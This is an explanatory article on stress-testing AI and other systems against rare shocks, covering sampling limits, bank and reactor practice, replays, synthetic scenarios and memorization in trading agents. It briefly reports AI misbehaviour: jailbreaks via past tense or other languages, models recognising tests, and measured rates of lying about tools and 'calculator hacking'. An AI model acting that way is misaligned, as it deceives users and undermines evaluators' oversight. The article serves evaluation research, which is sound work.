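# Stress-testing AI systems against rare, high-impact inputs by combining past and synthetic scenarios

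## What a stress test is and what to settle before running one

A stress test runs a system through severe conditions that ordinary use rarely produces, to find out whether it survives them. Bank supervisors test balance sheets against hypothetical recessions, and nuclear engineers check reactor designs against the worst earthquakes on record. To stress-test an AI system, the tester gives it the inputs that an extreme event would produce and observes how it responds.

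The *system under test* is the AI system together with its safeguards and connected tools. A *scenario* is a full description of the inputs and surrounding conditions for one test run, and the *shock* is the sudden change in conditions that makes the scenario severe. A *breach* is an outcome that crosses a failure limit the tester set in advance. Stress tests deal with the *tail*, the rare and extreme end of a range of inputs or losses.

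A hypothetical AI system screens 10 million card payments a day. It gives each one a fraud score and blocks those above a cut-off. A breach is a day on which it blocks more than 5% of genuine payments or lets fraud exceed a set sum. The system faces both accidental shocks, such as a pandemic that changes what people buy, and fraudsters who notice which payments go through and adapt.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

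Suppose the payment system wrongly blocks 1% of genuine payments on a normal day, but 40% of them on one day in 500. Its long-run average is 1.08%, almost the same as that of a system with no bad days, even though the bad day leaves nearly four million payments blocked. An average weights each input by how often it occurs, so rare inputs barely affect it.

A test can miss rare failures for separate reasons, so testing more carefully does not always help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three requirements for any evaluation that tries to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in real use, and good behaviour must extend beyond the particular inputs tested. An otherwise sound test can fail because it has too few cases, because the inputs change, or because a user is hostile.

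**A test with too few cases can miss rare failures.** If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, each independently of the others, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the system would pass every test less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the rate. This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

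A system that passes all 3,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At 10 million uses a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day.

The limit applies to the underlying rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have wrongly treated the rule as a limit of three on the number of future events. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the next 3,000 uses would bring three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

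Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to check whether language models refuse. A perfect score leaves an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a model would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. Small tests are much better at detecting common failures. If the true rate were 1%, 299 prompts would be enough to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%.

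The sample size depends on what counts as one test. The payment system handles 10 million payments a day, but breaches are counted by day, so one year without a breach gives only *n* = 365. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with up to about three breach days a year. Showing that breaches happen no more than once in ten years would take about 30 years without one. Both calculations assume that days are independent, which the days of a pandemic are not.

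Test prompts have the same problem when their author writes them in families from a few templates. In one of Kaur's worked cases, with 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the sample provides only about 29% of the information its size suggests. At that rate, 3,000 such prompts provide roughly as much information as 880 independent ones.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects in drug trials. A large general test can therefore still leave a high limit for a small subgroup. If only 60 of 3,000 clean cases come from crisis conditions, the limit for those conditions is 3/60, or 5%.

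**Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs on which developers built or tested a system and those it receives in use. More testing on the old inputs doesn't remove this difference. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all of a system's failures occur on inputs that the test almost never samples but that real users enter constantly. The system could then pass any number of tests and still have a failure rate near 100% in use. To conclude anything about deployment, the tester has to assume some link between the two sets of inputs.

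The credit-scoring company FICO supplies fraud-detection software that covers 2 billion cards. According to *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* (Dave, 2022), the software was built on the assumption that people would make more purchases in shops than online, where purchases had historically involved more fraud. When the pandemic pushed shoppers online in 2020, fraud scores rose, and the software marked millions of legitimate purchases for denial. FICO says its analysts stepped in before many customers noticed.

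In an August 2020 survey reported in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), around 35% of banks said the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. The survey covered 26 banks holding about 88% of UK bank assets, so it was fairly representative, but it gives little idea of how bad the damage was.

**Hostile inputs.** A flaw that affects one payment in a million hardly matters if payments trigger it only by chance. But a fraudster who finds the flaw can exploit it with every payment they send. How often an input appeared in past data then no longer predicts how often it will appear in the future.

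The pandemic brought this problem along with the shift in shopping. Kahn (2020) reports in *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* that the fraud-detection company Feedzai was seeing more thieves use stolen cards for groceries that April. Thieves had often bought expensive goods, but some of these, such as costly airline tickets, were no longer on sale, and groceries stand out less. An executive at the security company Avast told Kahn that sophisticated hackers may even set off false alarms before an attack, so that analysts learn to ignore the alerts.

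Language models have an equivalent weakness. Kaur notes that attackers have bypassed refusals by putting a request in the past tense or in another language. In a *static test*, the tester fixes the inputs before knowing the system or its defences, so the test can miss such attacks. An *adaptive attacker* observes the defences and changes the inputs in response.

### How banks and engineers came to test for extremes

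In finance, stress testing developed around a measure called value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. Brown (2025), in *Technology Risk Lessons from the Rise of DeepSeek*, traces the measure to the stock market crash of October 1987, which persuaded many risk managers that rare events that could not be calculated dominated long-term results. Value-at-risk marked the limit within which statistics could be trusted. Beyond that limit, market prices might not exist and institutions might fail.

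The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) shows how value-at-risk entered regulation. The committee, a group of supervisors from leading economies, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against market losses. Banks had to compute value-at-risk daily at the 99th percentile, using at least one year of data and a price shock equivalent to ten trading days. They then had to hold capital equal to the previous day's value-at-risk or three times the average over the past 60 business days, whichever was higher. A bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million the previous day and an average of $8 million would need $24 million.

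The committee chose a multiplier of three partly to cover losses that build up over a long bad spell, and partly because it did not fully trust the models. It noted that real price movements have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves occur more often than the usual bell curve implies. Correlations can also change abruptly, and models cannot adequately capture exceptional market events. One could add that a year has only about 250 trading days, so an estimate of the worst 1% rests on two or three of them. The multiplier gave banks a cushion against these problems, but it did not show what would happen to them in a particular crisis.

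Stress tests were meant to fill that gap. Brown recalls that risk managers looked for a "plausible extreme", often starting with a market move three to ten times value-at-risk and then consulting the crashes of 1929, 1987 and later years. The scenarios had to be extreme enough to bring out effects absent from ordinary days, yet plausible enough that people could guess what choices they would have. Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, objected that these scenarios carried no probabilities, so a bank had one forecast from its risk model, another from its stress tests, and no way to combine them. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to an AI developer's collection of alarming test cases.

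The financial crisis made stress tests central to bank supervision. Bernanke (2013) explains in *Stress Testing Banks* how the 2009 US tests worked. Economists wrote a scenario in which the economy deteriorated sharply. Supervisors estimated each bank's losses and revenues under it, projected the bank's remaining capital, and compared that with regulatory benchmarks. Ten of the 19 firms had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Later scenarios were at least as severe as a typical bad US recession since the Second World War, and often added something worse, such as an exceptionally large fall in house prices. The banks with the largest trading businesses also faced a market shock about as severe as that of late 2008.

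Engineers developed a similar idea without starting from a loss distribution. A design-basis event is one that a plant or structure must survive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis accident* defines the accident version as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the systems needed for public health and safety. Designers need numbers to use such an event, so the Department of Energy's *Design Basis* includes the specific values, or ranges of values, that bound the design.

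The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* give a good method for deciding how severe the event should be when it is a natural hazard. Designers start from the most severe earthquake, flood or storm on record for the site and its surroundings. They add a margin because the records are short and inaccurate, though the criteria leave its size to judgement. They then consider appropriate combinations of the natural event with normal and accident conditions inside the plant, and take account of how important each safety function is.

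Value-at-risk includes a frequency, which the reactor rule lacks, but it doesn't cover what happens beyond the limit. Someone testing an AI system usually wants to know both how often the limit is exceeded and what happens when it is.

### What to settle before the first run

The tester first has to decide what belongs to the system under test. For example, whether FICO's system "failed" in 2020 depends on whether a team of 20 analysts counts as part of it. The software alone would have blocked millions of genuine purchases, but the analysts prevented this by advising US banks to review and reject only payments scoring above 900, rather than the old cut-off of 850. Dave reports that this spared the banks from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments above the old cut-off.

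For the hypothetical payment system, the boundary includes the scoring model, the cut-off, the data feeds and the automatic alarms, but not the human analysts. They are excluded because a breach can happen within a single day, and the test should show what the software does before anyone has time to change it. A second run with the analysts included would then measure how much they help.

For a language model, the test boundary would normally include the filters on requests and answers, and any tools the model can operate. Results from testing the model alone may not hold for the whole product. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use because it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

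**What counts as a breach.** A failure on one input is not necessarily a breach. The payment system can block 10,000 genuine payments in a day and stay far below its limit of roughly 500,000. The limit also covers missed fraud, because raising the cut-off blocks fewer genuine payments but lets more fraud through. Otherwise, a developer could meet a limit on blocked payments by blocking nothing, or a limit on missed fraud by blocking everything.

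The definition must be something the tester can measure. Banks often learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, perhaps weeks later. So the tester needs a rule for how long to wait before counting a given day's fraud, and should write it down before having a reason to prefer a convenient one.

Estimating the cost of a breach helps to decide how rare it needs to be. For some past AI failures, the cost is known. Dave cites a $304 million writedown at the property company Zillow, which relied on a price-forecasting algorithm and paid more for homes than it could resell them for. For events that have never happened, the estimate has to come from a scenario. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI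 risks.

The scenarios a system must survive come from two main sources. A *replay* runs the system on the recorded conditions of a past event, such as the payments of March 2020. A *synthetic scenario* is one that somebody writes, simulates or generates. *Scenario augmentation* enlarges a set of recorded scenarios with altered, combined or generated ones, much as the reactor criteria add margins and combinations to the historical record. Invented scenarios are constrained by *plausibility*, which is how compatible a scenario is with what is known about how its variables move together. For example, online shopping can double while travel spending collapses, but it is less plausible that every category of spending would double while household income halves.

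A stress test of the payment system should include at least a sudden change in what people buy, a change in how they buy it, and an outbreak of new fraud tactics. It should also combine them, since they arrived together in 2020. The test can deliberately leave out conditions the system can't help with, such as an outage of the national card network.

Severity also needs a fixed reference. Bernanke wanted bank scenarios to stay severe in absolute terms even when the economy was strong. Otherwise the test would be easiest in good times, which is when banks ought to be preparing. Similarly, an AI developer who defines a crisis as "twice as bad as last year" will run an easier test after a quiet year.

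The opposite mistake is to think only about catastrophes. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, one stock lost $593 billion of market value in a day. Brown knew of no stress test that had included such an event. The risk managers Brown spoke to had thought hard about AI, but had assumed that only a very big AI event could do much damage outside the sector. Brown finds it useful to run a *reverse stress test* instead, which starts from a breach and looks for the scenarios that would cause it.

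The pass mark can require the system to survive every scenario on a list, as the reactor criteria do, or it can set a maximum frequency of breaches. Requiring the system to survive every scenario works well when the list is short and comes from history. It works less well with synthetic scenarios, because a determined tester can always invent one that breaks the system, so the result would depend mostly on the tester's imagination.

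For accidental shocks, the hypothetical payment system passes if it is expected to have no more than one breach day in ten years. Nobody can wait 30 years for the evidence, so the test has to concentrate on severe days and then correct for having done so. The standard method is *importance sampling*, which samples failures more often than they occur and then reweights the results to recover the true rate. Hostile inputs need a separate pass mark because an attacker has no fixed frequency. That mark could be based on the effort it takes to cause a breach.

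Kaur offers a way to set a figure like "once in ten years" by deriving the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system is *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one. Releasing is worthwhile only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. If those odds are *O* before the test, the test must multiply them by 1/(*LO*) or less. With *L* = 100 and even odds at the start, the evidence must cut the odds at least a hundredfold.

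That converts into a number of tests. Suppose "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half of that. Kaur calculates that 915 tests without a failure would be enough. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the figure rises to 9,204, and at 0.01% it is 92,097. The weak point is that somebody has to choose the starting odds.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is better to be candid and use all the information available, and that caution can backfire in later calculations. Skipping that judgement and treating the rule-of-three limit as the real failure rate, to be safe, can have this effect. A new system with 3,000 clean tests has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so an old one with a long record and a known failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would look better, even if everything else that engineers know about the two suggests that the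 new one is better.

**All of this should be settled before the results come in.** If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 tests will show no failures about 5% of the time. A developer who keeps repeating the run with fresh cases has about a 40% chance of getting a clean one within ten attempts. The final report would then be badly misleading, even though every run was honest. Moving the breach limit from 5% to 6% after a day at 5.5% has much the same effect. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register the harm categories, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide on deployment.

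Fixing the number of tests in advance is inconvenient, because developers want to look at results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that allows this. It bounds the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. The bound holds after every test simultaneously, so a developer can check it each time and stop once it is low enough without invalidating the guarantee. The developer still has to choose the threshold and the acceptable chance of error before starting.

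## Replaying past shocks

A severe scenario is easiest to defend if it has already happened. Nobody can dismiss March 2020 as far-fetched, and we know its variables can move together the way they did. The difficulty is turning a record of the event into inputs for a system that has changed since or didn't exist then.

### From an old event to a test

A replay has five steps: choose the episodes, recover their conditions, map those conditions onto today's inputs, run the system, and score the breaches. For the hypothetical payment system, the tester might choose March 2020, a past theft of millions of card numbers, and the busiest shopping day on record. The tester should pick episodes by how much the inputs changed, before seeing how the system performs on them.

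Recovering the conditions means giving the system the information it would have had at the time and nothing later. A customer's file today, for example, includes fraud reports that nobody had then. Some financial researchers are very careful about this. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a test that replays each headline at the minute it was published. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) cut off every input to a set of trading agents at the market close when they had to decide, then audited the saved inputs and found no later information.

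The gap left by payments that the fraud system blocked in 2020 is harder to fill, because the bank often never learned which were fraudulent. The log also includes payments that customers tried on a second card because that system had refused the first. The tester can drop the blocked payments or estimate their outcomes, and should probably report the results both ways.

Mapping a past shock onto today's data takes some care because repeating the same change can produce impossible values. Suppose online groceries rose from 5% to 15% of grocery spending in 2020, and the share is now 40%. Tripling the current share would give 120%. Multiplying the odds instead keeps the result below 100%. The odds rose from 5:95 to 15:85, a factor of about 3.35, and applying that factor to the odds for today's 40% share gives a new share of about 69%.

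The tester then runs the payments in time order, because the system judges each one partly by the customer's recent purchases. The cut-off and alarms stay as they are in real use. A day counts as a breach if the system exceeds the limits set beforehand, and the tester also records how far it exceeded them and how long it took to recover. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), which proposes a simulated stock market, would compare replayed crashes with the real ones on the size and duration of the fall, the widening of the gap between buying and selling prices, and the recovery time.

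### How banks and engineers reuse old events

Banks have a standard version of this procedure called *historical simulation*. A bank takes the percentage change in every relevant price and interest rate on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. It applies each day's changes to today's prices and rates and recalculates the value of the portfolio it holds now. That gives 500 hypothetical profits and losses, and the fifth-worst is roughly the 99% value-at-risk. The bank doesn't have to assume anything about correlations, because it applies all of a day's changes together.

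The weakness is that a change from a calm month counts the same as one from a turbulent month, even if markets are turbulent now. In 1998 the finance professors John Hull and Alan White proposed rescaling each old change to current volatility:

rescaled change = old change × (volatility now ÷ volatility then)

If a share fell 4% when its typical daily move was 1%, and the typical move is now 2%, the rescaled fall is 8%.

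Rescaling past shocks to current volatility makes sense for forecasting tomorrow's losses, but it can defeat the purpose of a stress test. A 10% fall from a period when typical moves were 4% becomes a 2.5% fall if typical moves are now 1%. The test would then be easiest in calm times, which is what Bernanke wanted bank supervisors to avoid. A stress tester can avoid this problem by rescaling shocks upwards but never downwards.

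A river catchment may have only a few decades of rainfall records, and the region's worst storm may have missed it by 50 kilometres. Hydrologists can use *storm transposition* to place that storm's recorded rainfall pattern over the catchment, adjusting the amounts for how much moisture the air there can supply. For example, if a storm dropped 300 mm of rain where the atmosphere can hold at most 60 mm of water, and the limit over the new catchment is 54 mm, the transposed storm drops 270 mm. They then use a model of the river to test whether a dam would hold. Hydrologists only move storms within a region where the same kind of storm could occur, so they wouldn't move a coastal hurricane over a mountain range.

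A payment company could do the same with shocks from other countries. In November 2016, India abruptly withdrew banknotes worth 86% of its cash in circulation, and many people turned to digital payments. A company in another country where cash is common could replay that surge, adjusted for how much its own customers rely on cash. The adjusted surge would be small in a country that has nearly stopped using cash.

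In 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo published simulations based on 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Engineers reconstructed the vehicles' movements from crash records and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. In the 52 runs where the software replaced the driver who had set off the crash, it avoided every crash. In the 39 runs where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle struck the simulated car from behind.

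Those results describe the software of 2021, and they come from situations in which human drivers failed. Software that makes different mistakes from people could pass all of these tests and still crash on roads where people drive safely. Replays of past fraud have the same bias, because they contain the attacks that worked against an older system.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Companies can also replay ordinary use to predict how a new system will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, and the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company does this with ChatGPT conversations:

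1. The team samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team fixes a grading procedure for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
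5. After release, the same graders run on real conversations to check the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

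OpenAI compared the replay method with its existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). The gap narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 without three extremism cases. In those cases, every model scored zero on the difficult prompts, so the existing tests predicted no change.

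Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the replay. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but nobody can identify them before release.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

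| Behaviour | Replay forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. The median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5, so most forecasts were useful, though a few were very wrong.

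To trace the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Because the users' messages came from the right period, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. The simulation turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. Had it been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since fixed.

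Tools are a more lasting problem because a coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model comparing real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, among other aids.

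The method can't find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. The limit is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because the team assumed its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 should appear about 20 times, and has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of one million.

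The strongest argument for replay is probably that it greatly reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each set of traditional evaluations.

Outsiders can't normally get a company's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough check.

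Deployment simulation measures ordinary behaviour, but a developer could turn it into a stress test by sampling only conversations from the first weeks of a pandemic or the days of a bank run. The five steps would work the same way.

### Withholding the worst events

Passing a replay means less if the system learned from the same event. For example, if a fraud model's training data include March 2020, they already contain the correct answers for a replay of that month. One solution is to remove the worst events from the training data, retrain the system, and test it on those events.

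*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses past storms to test FourCastNet, an AI weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records. The researchers removed every training sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Because lower pressure means a stronger storm, this roughly meant removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

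Removing those samples shrank the training data by a quarter, which might have hurt the model's performance whichever samples were removed. So the researchers trained a control version on an equally small dataset that kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

The control performed about as well as the model trained on all the data. The version trained without strong storms failed badly. The pressures it forecast barely went below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 storms in this dataset are below 970. If a storm was already strong at the start of the forecast, the model predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign of the error. Yet its global weather scores were about the same as the other versions', so the usual tests would have missed the problem.

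The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. It could still predict some of the Category 5 storms in the western Pacific after training without that region's strong storms, apparently by learning from storms in other oceans. Strong cyclones outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure was just as low, because they work differently.

The same thing seems to have happened with the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain across the area in 12 hours, while the AI models' training data for Dubai never exceeded 33 mm. Two of the three models examined, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers found many similar storms elsewhere in the training data with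 at least as much rain, and no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain. They didn't retrain the models from scratch without those storms, so the evidence is weaker than in the cyclone experiment. If the researchers are right, the models had learned something like storm transposition.

AI hurricane forecasting has improved much since FourCastNet. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model whose five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional system. Its wind speed forecasts were also more accurate than those of a specialized American hurricane model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using it during the 2025 season. The researchers trained the model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones and on global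 weather data, which understate the strongest winds.

Models without that extra training still have trouble with intensity. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) replayed 178 past cyclones. A related DeepMind model forecast location better than Europe's main physics-based system for about 90% of the 2025 storms they could compare, but it still underestimated peak winds.

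These models learned from records that include very strong storms, so their success doesn't show that they could handle one stronger than any on record. For the payment system, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without data from 2020 and then replay March 2020. If the retrained model fails, the version trained on all the data may still cope with another pandemic, but there is little reason to trust it with a shock unlike any in its training data.

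### Few events and fixed reactions

Most systems have only a handful of crises to replay. Even if future crises resemble past ones, passing five replays doesn't rule out a high failure rate, because a system that fails 45% of crises would still pass five in a row about 5% of the time.

A single unusual year can also dominate the results. Wang tested trading agents on company earnings announcements from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Simply buying shares before every announcement earned 0.18% per trade after costs. The hundreds of trades looked like a large sample, but almost all of the gain came from 2020.

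Replay also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. The thieves who bought groceries with stolen cards in April 2020 were responding to that month's conditions, and they would have acted differently against a different system. In a replayed stock market crash, a trading system can sell any amount without pushing the price down. Deployment simulation has this problem too, because the user's next message in the record was written in response to the old model's reply. OpenAI therefore regenerates only one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns made little difference to its estimates in early experiments, though that may not hold for long tasks or for users trying to break the system.

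A stress test can instead reconstruct a shock's starting conditions and let simulated people react. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* proposes this for the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and for the crash of March 2020. The 2020 simulation passes if the market falls by 25% to 45%. This target is easy to hit because the designers also lower the market's underlying value and make the simulated traders more averse to losses. Matching the size of a known crash doesn't show that the traders would react correctly to a new one.

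### Models that know how the crisis ended

Unlike most older forecasting systems, language models have been trained on text about the crises that testers want to replay. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might classify the article as optimistic, while a model trained on text about 2008 might classify it as negative, even though the article itself contains no later information. The paper proves that once a model has been trained on the outcomes, no one can tell from its forecasts alone whether it is reasoning or remembering.

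The effect on test results can be large. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The market rose by almost the same amount in the two test periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period.

That comparison doesn't prove that memory was responsible, because the two periods could have differed in other ways. As *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* points out, scores from before and after the training cutoff can't by themselves separate leaked knowledge from skill. In a second, more direct experiment, Li and colleagues removed important events from the agents' inputs or replaced real prices with random ones. The agents still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time.

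To isolate memory, Wang asked whether a share would beat the market around an earnings announcement, giving only the company's stock symbol and the dates. One model was right for 59.2% of announcements from before its training cutoff and 53.3% of later ones. It had no news or prices to reason from, so the difference probably came from memory.

Telling the model to forget what happened after a given date doesn't work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those after, but only 40% for quarters after its real training cutoff.

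Asking the model what it knows isn't much more reliable. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions about past prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions, where guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time. Telling it to answer as if on a past date cut the share it claimed to know from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. A tester who relied on these claims would have counted many remembered answers as forecasts.

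Another approach is to hide names and dates. How well this works depends on what is left:

- **Text often gives the company away.** In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models identified the company behind masked news in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%.
- **Numbers reveal less.** *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a trading test that hides both the company and the date but keeps figures such as returns and volatility. Attempts to recover the company and date together succeeded at most 1.5% of the time.

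A model that can't identify the company may still recognize the general situation. For example, a collapse in bank shares after a housing boom resembles the 2008 financial crisis even if the banks' names are changed.

Testers can at least measure how much recognising a past crisis affects a system's decisions. If the decisions change when the system learns the name of the crisis, the replay is partly testing its memory. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) replayed COVID-19 at three levels of disclosure. The standard version left out the dates and described the virus in general terms. A second also hid the country and replaced the numbers with descriptions, and a third named COVID-19 and gave the dates. In *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), which uses bank news to estimate risks to the financial system, hiding the banks' identities changed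 the estimates by 12% to 14% but not the overall conclusion.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a statistical check for this bias. The tester asks the model to recall whether each outcome was up or down, then checks whether its forecasts are more accurate for the events it seems to remember.

The safest course is to test the model on events that happened after its training data ends. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring that date, since the published one can be misleading. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell to chance after mid-2021, although its official cutoff is December 2023. A stricter option is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with economic statistics.

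There may have been no crisis in the months since a model's training cutoff. Models trained only on older text would solve this, but those that Qian and colleagues tried were so small that they scored no better than chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. For now, the crises that testers most want to replay, such as those of 2008 and 2020, are covered at length in the training data of every leading language model.

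These replays are still useful when the test doesn't depend on predicting what happened next. A tester could replay the news and prices of October 2008 to see whether a trading agent stays within its risk limits and reports its losses honestly. To test its judgement, the tester would have to change the history enough that remembering the real outcome wouldn't help.

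## Generating shocks that have not happened

A synthetic scenario can be worse than anything on record, and its outcome can't be in a language model's training data. But the tester has to supply everything that a recording would already contain, including how the variables move together. There are four main ways to generate such scenarios.

| Method | What the tester decides | What fills in the rest | Common mistake |
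|---|---|---|---|
| Expert narrative | A story and its main figures | Economic models and judgement | Leaving out what the experts can't imagine |
| Measured change | Which input to move, and how far | Often nothing | Combinations that could hardly occur |
| Fault injection | What breaks, and when | A simulator or a recording | Breaking one thing at a time, on a quiet day |
| Generative model | How extreme the result should be | Patterns learned from data | Invented details that look real |

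### How the Federal Reserve writes a recession

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a hypothetical recession used to test 32 large US banks. The scenario begins with a narrative in which investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, asset prices collapse, households spend less, and companies cut jobs and investment. It then gives quarterly values for 28 variables from early 2026 to early 2029. Unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices by 39%. Share prices fall by about 58% in the first three quarters.

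The Fed's economists follow written guides when they choose these figures. The guides give a range for many of the variables, such as a fall of 30% to 45% for commercial property prices, and this year the Fed mostly picked values near the upper third of each range. The guide for share prices requires a bigger fall after prices have risen, which helps keep the test from getting easier in a boom.

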